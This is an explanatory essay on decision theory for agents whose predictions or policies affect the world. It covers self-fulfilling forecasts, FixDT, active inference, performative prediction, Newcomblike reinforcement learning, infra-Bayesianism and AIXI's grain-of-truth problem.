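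Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. She loses three points for every ten by which a published forecast puts her above 50 per cent, so a forecast of 60 gives her 57. The forecast that comes true is about 57.7 if all voters believe it, or about 58.7 if only half do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 theory needs to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never discover the right figure. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow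 class of data.

### A reaction with three correct forecasts

A continuous reaction can also have several fixed points. Suppose the robot in the corridor reads the forecast p, makes three random draws that each come out "left" with probability p, and follows the majority. It turns left if all three draws are "left", which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these give

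R(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting this equal to p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the correct forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1.

Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.6 and, after each round, publishes the observed frequency of left turns as her next forecast. Her forecasts are 0.6, 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and 0.998. If she starts at 0.4, they fall towards zero just as quickly. The points 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because a forecast near either of them produces a frequency that is nearer still. A forecast of exactly one half is correct, but that point is *repelling*, because each round multiplies a nearby forecast's distance from one half by about 1.5.

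The robot's program and the corridor don't determine which of the three forecasts will come true. If the forecaster knows how the robot reacts, she can make it turn left by publishing 1, or right by publishing 0, and be correct either way.

### Letting beliefs choose actions

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, gives this power to the agent itself. Demski, who sets it out in *FixDT*, credits its ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. A FixDT agent doesn't start with a probability distribution. It starts with a function b, which takes any distribution p and returns what the agent thinks would happen if it believed p. The agent then adopts a distribution that meets two conditions:

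1. It must be self-consistent, so b(p) = p.
2. Among the self-consistent distributions, it must have the highest expected utility.

For the weather forecaster, b returns the same distribution whatever she believes, so only one forecast qualifies and she has nothing to choose. An agent's own movements, however, can depend on what it predicts. For example, an engineer might wire a motor to run whenever the agent's probability that it will run is above three quarters. The agent can then start the motor by becoming confident that it will start.

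Suppose a robot faces the $5 and $10 notes again, and its arm takes the $10 with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the robot's own probability of taking it. The self-consistent forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1 yield $5, $7.50 and $10 on average. The robot adopts the forecast 1 and takes the $10. It compares whole forecasts, so it never has to divide by the probability of an action it is sure it won't take.

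In this theory, an action is any part of the world that responds to what the agent believes, so the agent doesn't need a list of actions. Demski compares his fingers, which type what he expects them to type, to troops who go where their general expects.

### What a FixDT agent can't learn

Demski doubts that the theory works for an agent that has to learn what it controls, though he offers a sketch of his reasons, not a proof. The agent sees only what happens after the forecast it adopts, not what would have happened under another forecast.

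A false hypothesis can therefore rule out a good forecast and never pay for it. Suppose the robot gives half its weight to the correct reaction, 3p² − 2p³, and half to a false one, p/2, which moves every forecast halfway towards zero. Its overall b is the average of the two, and a forecast is self-consistent if

p = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½(p/2)

The only solution is p = 0. The robot is sure it will take the $5, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so neither gains weight, and the robot keeps taking the $5 forever. This happens whenever the false hypothesis has a weight above 20 per cent. If its weight is 10 per cent, the robot can adopt a forecast of about p = 0.94, and will then take the $10 about 99 times in 100. The correct hypothesis predicts this rate, while the false one predicts 47 times in 100 and so soon loses its weight. Demski likens the problem to the cancelled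 bets that can keep an agent with a logical inductor from ever taking the $10.

Demski's other difficulty concerns repelling fixed points. Suppose a robot guards two doors and does best to watch each with equal probability, so that burglars can't guess which it will watch. With the three-draw reaction, a forecast of one half is self-consistent. But if the robot forecasts a 0.52 chance of watching the left door, it will watch that door 53 per cent of the time, and this evidence favours hypotheses that move the forecast further from one half. The fixed point at 1 is attracting, because a forecast of 0.95 produces a frequency of 0.993, which supports moving towards 1. An agent can therefore learn attracting fixed points, but these may be terrible, and a repelling one may be the best available.

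According to a review posted with *FixDT*, settling for attracting points does no harm, and an agent could use them to learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches that can each be up or down. One is a fair coin and the other responds to the agent's forecast, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In the review's first version, the responsive switch's chance of being up is further from 50 per cent than the forecast. An agent that starts by giving equal weight to both possibilities can then adopt a forecast of 68 per cent "up" for both switches. The switch it controls will be up 85 per cent of the time and the coin 50 per cent, so the agent can tell them apart. In the second version, the responsive switch's chance of being up is closer to 50 per cent than the forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is then 50 per cent for both switches, and the agent can't tell which one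 it controls.

### Acting by predicting

The idea that movements follow from beliefs also appears in *active inference*, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the brain sends out predictions of what the body is about to feel, instead of sending commands to the muscles, as is usually assumed. According to *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, we believe that we will make a movement, and reflexes in the spinal cord then move the muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

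The researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of a cup of tea in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose I predict that I will soon be holding the cup, but my hand is empty. I could remove the error by giving up the prediction, as perception does, or by picking up the cup. *Active inference and speech motor control* assigns these two methods to different senses. In its illustration, a speaker keeps her prediction of how her muscles will feel and moves them until they feel that way, but she revises her prediction of what she will hear.

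An agent that only reduced its prediction errors would seek a dull, predictable environment. Kulveit explains that the theory gives an agent goals through *fixed priors*, predictions that no evidence can change. For example, a person whose body always predicts a normal temperature will put on a jumper when it gets cold. He says few neuroscientists now dispute that the brain predicts its sensory inputs, but more dispute whether the same machinery guides action.

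FixDT and active inference both let the agent's expectations drive its movements. Active inference biases those expectations towards success, while FixDT requires them to be accurate. Demski considers adding the bias towards success to FixDT so that the agent's expectations move towards good fixed points. An engineer could do this with a motor that shifts the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them, but the motor would need a way to rank outcomes, and might as well make the whole decision.

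The agent could also bias its own beliefs. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week about 5 per cent more banks fail than it forecast, so its honest forecasts keep rising. If the network cuts every forecast by 10 per cent, it may calm people. But the published figures are then no longer honest probabilities, and viewers who notice the cut can add the 10 per cent back.

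*Agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 essay, shows how treating a goal as a fixed belief can go wrong. A runner has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't. She thinks the probability that she will train is 0.25, so her chance of winning is 12 per cent. If she fixes her belief in winning at 28 per cent, her beliefs are consistent only if the probability that she trains is 0.75. This makes her more likely to win, but somebody who wanted to win would simply train. If she fixes the belief at 40 per cent, even being certain to train wouldn't make her beliefs consistent, so she has to believe something false about what training does.

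The essay suggests applying a gentle upward pull to the runner's belief that she will train, instead of fixing that belief. Evidence constrains her estimates of what training does, but not her belief about whether she will train, because whatever she believes about that will come true. A slight pull could therefore raise that belief almost to certainty while hardly distorting the others. The essay presents this as better than FixDT, which has to find every self-consistent forecast before picking the best one and, according to the essay, brings back the five-and-ten problem. But the essay notes that an agent following such pulls might get stuck at a poor fixed point, and the idea has no complete mathematical formulation yet.

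### Retraining in a world that reacts

Engineers rarely know the reaction R. They fit a model, put it to use, and fit it again when the data change. An engineer who keeps retraining a robot's world model is in this position, because each new model leads the planner to a new policy, which produces new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory of this process. Let L(θ, φ) be the average error of model θ on the data that arise when model φ is in use. Their two definitions are:

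- A model θ is *performatively stable* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, θ) for every other model φ. No other model fits the data that θ produces any better.
- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every other model φ. No other model would have a lower error once the world had reacted to it.

A bank shows the difference. It forecasts the probability p that a borrower will repay, and charges less interest when p is high, which makes repayment easier. Suppose the borrower repays with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is exactly right and has an average squared error of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 0.833. The borrower then repays with probability 0.767, so the forecast is almost seven points too high, but its average squared error is only 0.1833. It makes repayment more likely, and outcomes close to certain are easier to forecast. (The figures fit an example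 by Perdomo and colleagues in which a forecast changes the bias of a coin.)

A forecaster can reduce its error by fitting the forecast to the outcome, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the outcome to fit the forecast, which they call steering. Because steering is possible, rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy when a forecast has no influence. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that when a forecast does have influence, the best-scoring one is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome it helps produce.

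The goal of retraining is a stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single one if three conditions hold. First, the error must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters move away from their best values. Second, the slope of the error must change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. Third, the data must shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters, where ε is less than γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

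For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires the outcome's probability to change by less than the forecast does. In the bank's case, the probability changes by a fifth as much, and retraining moves a forecast of 0.7 to 0.74, then 0.748, then 0.7496. The three-draw robot breaks the condition because, near one half, the probability changes one and a half times as much as the forecast. Retraining still settles with this robot, but the final forecast depends on the initial one. With the contrary robot, the forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0.

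A stable model can also be bad. In the three-draw case, a forecast of one half is stable but has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even the only stable model can have the highest error of any model. This can't be seen from the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because all the data it produces agrees with it.

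Randomising the forecasts removes the need for a continuous reaction. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an engineer retrains with any of several standard methods and then picks at random among all the models she has trained so far, the mixture comes as close to stable as she likes, however the world reacts. Suppose the forecaster at the screen always publishes the contrary robot's average behaviour so far. Her forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and they approach 1/2. Over a long run the robot turns left half the time, and no single forecast would have fitted those turns noticeably better than hers did. Reflective oracles, the idealised devices that Wyeth and colleagues used for Self-AIXI, also randomise to avoid contradictions.

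Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a similar result for forecasts that affect only the outcome. A forecaster who may randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even within many subgroups. But such forecasts can still have the highest possible error and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The contrary robot's forecasts match its turns only on average. The robot always turns right when the screen shows 1/2 and left when it shows 3/7, so anyone who has read its program can predict every turn better than the screen does.

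## What happens when the world responds to the policy and not only to the actions?

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a driverless car should drive cautiously. Each morning the car picks a cautious or an assertive style at random, and other drivers can't tell which one it is using. On cautious days it has fewer accidents and takes a little longer, so the engineer decides caution is worth the extra time. The company then deploys a fleet that always drives cautiously. Other drivers learn this, cut the cars off and stop giving way to them. Journeys now take much longer than on the cautious days of the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

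*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and cites reports of people bullying timid driverless cars. In a more recent case, reported in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a woman goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because she knows the car will stop. One driver's video is weak evidence of how common this is. Waymo has been making its cars more assertive, but a manager there gave a different reason for the change: the cautious cars had been disrupting traffic, for example when a delivery truck blocked their lane (Wilkins, *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*).

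The engineer's experiment measured the effects of cautious driving when other drivers don't know what to expect. An action-conditional model μ(o | h, a) fitted to data from those days has no input for other drivers' expectations, so it will give the wrong forecast for the fleet, however much of that data the engineer collects.

Other drivers learn about this car by watching it, reading the news and meeting other cars of the same type. They can therefore treat two cars with identical histories differently because of what each car would do next. A longer history would solve the problem if drivers learned only by watching this one car, because its history would then contain everything they knew about it.

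### Adding the policy as an input

In the usual models of reinforcement learning, one rule gives the next state of the world and another gives the reward, and both depend on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* by giving both rules the policy as a further input:

T(s, a, π) gives the next state s′, and R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward.

Here π depends only on the current state, and both rules must also cover actions that π never takes.

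Once the policy is fixed, T and R are ordinary rules and forecasting works as before. But a model learned under one policy may be wrong about another, even if its training data include thousands of examples of every action in every state.

Game theorists would often treat the car's situation as a game in which the company chooses a policy and the drivers respond. They would usually assume that each driver does what is best for her. A Newcomblike decision process allows any response, including one from a driver who misjudges the small chance of a crash.

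The name comes from *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. It can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both (*two-boxing*). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if it expected the agent to two-box. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes, because the contents can no longer change, while evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1,000,000.

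In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

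| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the best policy is never to two-box. Yielding at a junction is similar. Letting another driver cut in is safer whatever she expects the car to do, but a car known for yielding will meet more drivers who cut in.

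In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't surprise it by randomising. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision process can represent this, because the reward then depends only on the action. They think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has a program's source code may be able to work out how likely the program is to one-box without being able to predict its random draw.

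### What a learner of action values settles on

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, update the estimates as rewards come in, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner starts by one-boxing half the time. Two-boxing earns it 10 on average and one-boxing earns it 5, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both actions earn less, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. The learner ends up two-boxing almost always and earning about 5. By then its estimates are correct, since under its policy two-boxing earns 5 and one-boxing earns nothing.

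Bell and colleagues explain this result with an idea from philosophy. Let qπ(a | s) be the value of action a in state s when the agent follows policy π. The policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes in a state has the highest qπ in that state. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

They prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if two conditions hold:

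- In the long run, it takes only the actions with the highest estimates.
- If its policy settles, its estimates approach the true values under that policy.

The proof is by contradiction. If the learner had settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, it would eventually estimate that another action was better and stop taking the inferior one, which means it had not settled. The widely used algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second condition if they keep trying every action, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face a process in which T and R change continuously with the policy.

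A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. So an agent that never tried two-boxing could one-box forever and earn 10. Exploration helped the agent that had never taken the $10 note, but here it can halve a learner's reward.

In some problems the best policy fails even the weaker condition. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which the agent takes the first with probability p. The first action pays 1 − 100(p − ½)² and the second always pays 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But a learner that explores will keep shifting towards the first action, because it always pays more. If it takes that action every time, it earns −24.

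### When does a ratifiable policy exist?

If T and R are continuous in the policy, at least one policy is ratifiable. This is easiest to see with one state and two actions, A and B. Let D(p) be how much more reward A gives than B when the agent takes A with probability p. Always taking A is ratifiable if D(1) is zero or more, and always taking B is ratifiable if D(0) is zero or less. Otherwise D is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and because it is continuous, it must be zero at some p in between. The two actions are equally good there, so taking A with that probability is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove the general case with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends the Brouwer theorem that guarantees a correct forecast when reactions are continuous.

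They expect that in many real cases the world's response varies continuously with the policy. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it. It could instead run the program many times and count the results, and its response would then change smoothly as the policy changed.

Several policies can also be ratifiable, and some may be much worse than others. Suppose the agent and another player each choose A or B, and the other player draws its choice from the same policy as the agent. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable. So is choosing A a third of the time, although it earns only 2/3 on average.

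### Learners that never settle

In *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1976, Death will come for a man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen the city where he predicts the man will be.

Suppose survival gives a reward of 10, and that if the man stays with probability p, Death chooses Damascus with probability p. The expected reward is then 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. The two are equal only when p is one half, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5, while a man who always stays or always flees is certain to die.

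An *ε-greedy* learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except when it explores, can never settle on a policy in this problem, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. While it mostly stays, Death waits in Damascus, so fleeing gives more reward. Once it mostly flees, staying becomes the better action. Over a long run the learner might spend half its days in each city, but Death knows which city it currently favours. If the learner goes to the other city on one day in a hundred, its average reward is about 0.2.

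Bell and colleagues also studied *softmax* learners, which can mix actions more evenly. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the temperature. As β falls towards zero, the learner concentrates on the actions with the highest estimates, but it can still divide its choices between two actions whose estimates are nearly equal.

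To test whether these learners settle, Bell and colleagues changed the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5. The best policy, which is also the ratifiable one, is then to flee two-thirds of the time, and both actions have an average reward of about 6.7. They lowered the temperature as a power of the number of rounds, and counted a run as a success if the learner valued fleeing at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. The true value of fleeing is 5 for a man who always flees. Over at least 20,000 runs at each setting, the learner reliably succeeded if the temperature fell slowly enough.

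Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem*, in which three actions form a ring. Each action's reward is the probability that the agent takes the next action in the ring. If the agent mostly takes one action, the action before it has the highest reward, so a learner keeps shifting backwards around the ring. When all three probabilities are above a quarter, each action also gets a bonus. Near an even mixture, this bonus is about five times the action's own probability.

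The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but the bonus pushes the learner away from it. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards for the three actions are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner takes the first action even more often. The even mixture is a repelling fixed point, like the forecast of one half for the three-draw robot. Bell and colleagues prove that if a softmax learner keeps exploring and updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate while its temperature falls to zero, then with probability one it never settles on a policy.

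Settling would not always be an improvement. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, which is the best it can do. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which scores −3 on average.

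In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1 per cent of the time kept changing the move it played most, and each change took longer to come than the one before. At any moment it almost always played one move, so it nearly always drew, and its average reward was about −0.09. Softmax learners also failed to settle in simulations. Bell and colleagues believe that neither type ever settles in this game, but they have not proved it.

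These problems are deliberately extreme. Most of a driverless car's surroundings respond only to the car's actions. Agents that learn action values also sometimes do well even against an opponent who knows their policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, some learn the best policy, which is to play all three moves equally often.

### Writing the prediction into the environment

A learner could avoid these failures by estimating the values of whole policies instead of actions. If it one-boxed every time for a while, and then two-boxed every time, it would find that one-boxing earns more. But there may be far too many policies to try, as with the robot that had more than two billion plans for five steps with a deck of cards. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that estimate a policy's value from its description, but say it isn't yet clear how practical these networks are.

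Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor set out in 2020, also compares whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to every possible environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of environments without assigning them probabilities, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* imagines an opponent called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment in the set where that policy does worst.

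Each environment in the set responds only to actions. But Murphy's pick depends on the policy, so the agent's choice of policy can affect which environment it meets. Diffractor and Vanessa use this to represent worlds that respond to policies:

1. For each possible policy, add an environment to the set that behaves as the world would if it had predicted that policy.
2. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, give it an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.
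3. Choose the policy with the best worst case.

With the rewards that Bell and colleagues use, Newcomb's problem becomes a table with two policies and two environments:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-boxes | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

Murphy never picks an environment with a wrong prediction, because the agent would then get an infinite reward. The worst case is therefore 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. Without the infinite rewards, the top right entry would be 0 and the bottom left would be 15. The worst case would then be 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the agent would two-box.

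Each column of the table is an ordinary action-conditional model. Together with Murphy, the columns describe a world that responds to the policy, which no single column does.

The method needs policies that don't randomise. An agent that one-boxed half the time would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments and its policy would look optimal. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat randomising as an action, such as tossing a coin that is part of the environment. In Death in Damascus, Death can predict that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. The method can also represent a man who has no coin to toss.

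### Is the infinite reward a cheat?

One critic of the theory objected that the infinite reward is artificial because it exists only to make Murphy avoid certain cases, which the theorist could just as well rule out by hand. The theory's conclusions would then seem to be only what the theorist had assumed.

Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't need the infinite reward if an environment's probabilities can add up to less than one. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works this out in detail. The state of the world includes the predicted policy. If the agent's action matches the prediction, the next state follows as usual. If it doesn't, every next state has probability zero and the process stops. The missing probability stands for the probability of a logical contradiction.

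This version gives each outcome a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss. A contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss, so Murphy has no reason to cause one. In Newcomb's problem, the worst-case loss is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. One of the two founders wrote that the infinite reward had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from the mathematics.

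The objection still has some force, because a contradiction now counts the same as the best possible outcome. Kosoy has acknowledged that adding the same constant to every loss can change what the theory recommends, unlike with the decision theories she compares it to.

Her main reply was that the real test is what happens when a learning agent faces such problems repeatedly, whereas causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. Standard reinforcement learning can fail to reach the best possible reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the problem meets a condition called *pseudocausality*. She added that this described what such a learner should achieve but did not yet provide a practical algorithm.

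The theory's answer also sometimes differs from the evidential one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.

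But the owner's policy affects whether the letter arrives. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, she gets it only when there are termites, and her average loss is $10,000. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows that an infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

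### A box the agent can see into

Now suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone *on seeing it full*. An agent that would do so gets the million, while one that would take both boxes finds the second one empty and gets $1,000.

Assume that the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, so that its policies differ only in what it would do if the box were full. The table is then:

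| If the box is full, the agent | Predicted to one-box if full | Predicted to two-box if full | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The top right entry is no longer infinite. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to two-box, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets to act in a way that contradicts the prediction. Both policies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that could earn a million.

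This problem violates pseudocausality, which roughly requires that outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of occurring. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one never sees a full one. In the situations it does face, it acts just as the better policy would, but it earns less.

Kosoy is inclined to think that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed here. An agent that is certain the box will be empty and then sees it full has learned that its belief was false. It should then drop that hypothesis rather than keep following the policy the hypothesis recommended. The critic replied that a good learner should still be able to solve such problems, and Kosoy said she suspected this could be proved impossible. She added that an agent following a related theory of hers, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would take only the full box in a repeated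 version of this problem, but would go wrong in some more complicated ones.

A little noise removes the difficulty. Suppose the predictor still fills the box 1 per cent of the time when it expects the agent to two-box. If it wrongly expects this of an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a full box and proving the prediction wrong. Because proving it wrong earns an infinite reward, any such chance is enough to make Murphy predict correctly. The worst case for one-boxing on seeing a full box rises to $1,000,000, while the worst case for two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

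In the version without infinite rewards, the agent also has to face the problem more than once. In a single round the two policies still tie, because a contradiction counts the same as getting both full boxes. But a contradiction also cancels the losses from every other round. If Murphy keeps making the wrong prediction about an agent that would one-box, the chance of avoiding a contradiction is 0.99 after one round and about 0.37 after a hundred. Over enough rounds, Murphy does better by predicting correctly almost every time, and one-boxing becomes the best policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a general theorem that the agent's worst-case loss approaches the lowest loss any policy could achieve in problems that satisfy pseudocausality.

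### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. One of their tests was Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

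p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With an accuracy of 1, this equals p, as in the version by Bell and colleagues. With an accuracy of 0.5, it is one half whatever the agent's policy is. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10α on average, and one that always two-boxes earns 11 − 10α:

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-boxing earns | Always two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
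| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

One-boxing is better than two-boxing when the accuracy is above 0.55 and worse when it is below. The agent calculates the expected reward for each value of p in a list and follows the one with the highest. In simulations of 1,000 rounds at each accuracy, it consistently chose the best policy and earned the reward the formula predicts. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus, where the agent has to randomise.

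But the agent's world model contained the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the agent didn't have to discover that the predictor was reading its policy. Aryal and colleagues say there was nothing for it to learn. Because the world was fully known, there was also no worst case to guard against. The agent calculated the ordinary expected reward of each policy, and any program that did the same with this model would one-box too. The experiment therefore shows that the software handles policy dependence correctly once someone has described it, but not that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn it from experience.

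Aryal and colleagues did test learning, but in a world that responds only to actions. The agent chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, choosing the better machine also carries some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepares for the worst case. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that started out 99 per cent sure its world was safe. A Bayesian agent with the correct initial probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

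Preparing for the worst hurt the infra-Bayesian agent's performance when 99 per cent of worlds were safe. Its median shortfall, compared with the best policy for its world, was 39.6, while that of a Bayesian agent with the correct initial probability was 0.4.

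## Can a universal learner include itself among the things it predicts?

The infra-Bayesian agent solved Newcomb's problem because its programmers had written the predictor into its world model. A universal learner is meant to learn about the predictor without this help. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate. It should eventually recognise a predictor that one of these hypotheses describes, but none of them describes a predictor as capable as AIXI itself.

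### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that keep rising towards the true value. The weighted average of all these environments has the same property, so AIXI's method of forecasting observations is itself one of its hypotheses. Its method of choosing actions is not, because AIXI must know which action has the higher value, and it can't determine this from estimates that are still rising. If the estimates for two actions are 0.61 and 0.58, the second may still overtake the first.

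Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. In Wyeth's words, "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it." Two AIXIs sharing an environment might still learn to predict each other, but the theorem that normally guarantees this doesn't apply to them.

### The grain of truth

That theorem requires a *grain of truth*, which means the learner must give the true world a positive probability. If that probability is w, the learner's probability for any history is at least w times the true one. Its total expected loss therefore exceeds a perfect forecaster's by at most −log w. If w is one in a thousand, that is about ten bits over the learner's lifetime, the same as the loss from giving even odds to ten events that were certain to happen.

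Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to games in 1993. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees what the others do, and plays the best reply to her beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain by changing only her own strategy.

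The condition is easy to meet for a short list of strategies. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who is sure the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is on the same list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains that the best reply is on the list whatever a player believes about t, so two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list.

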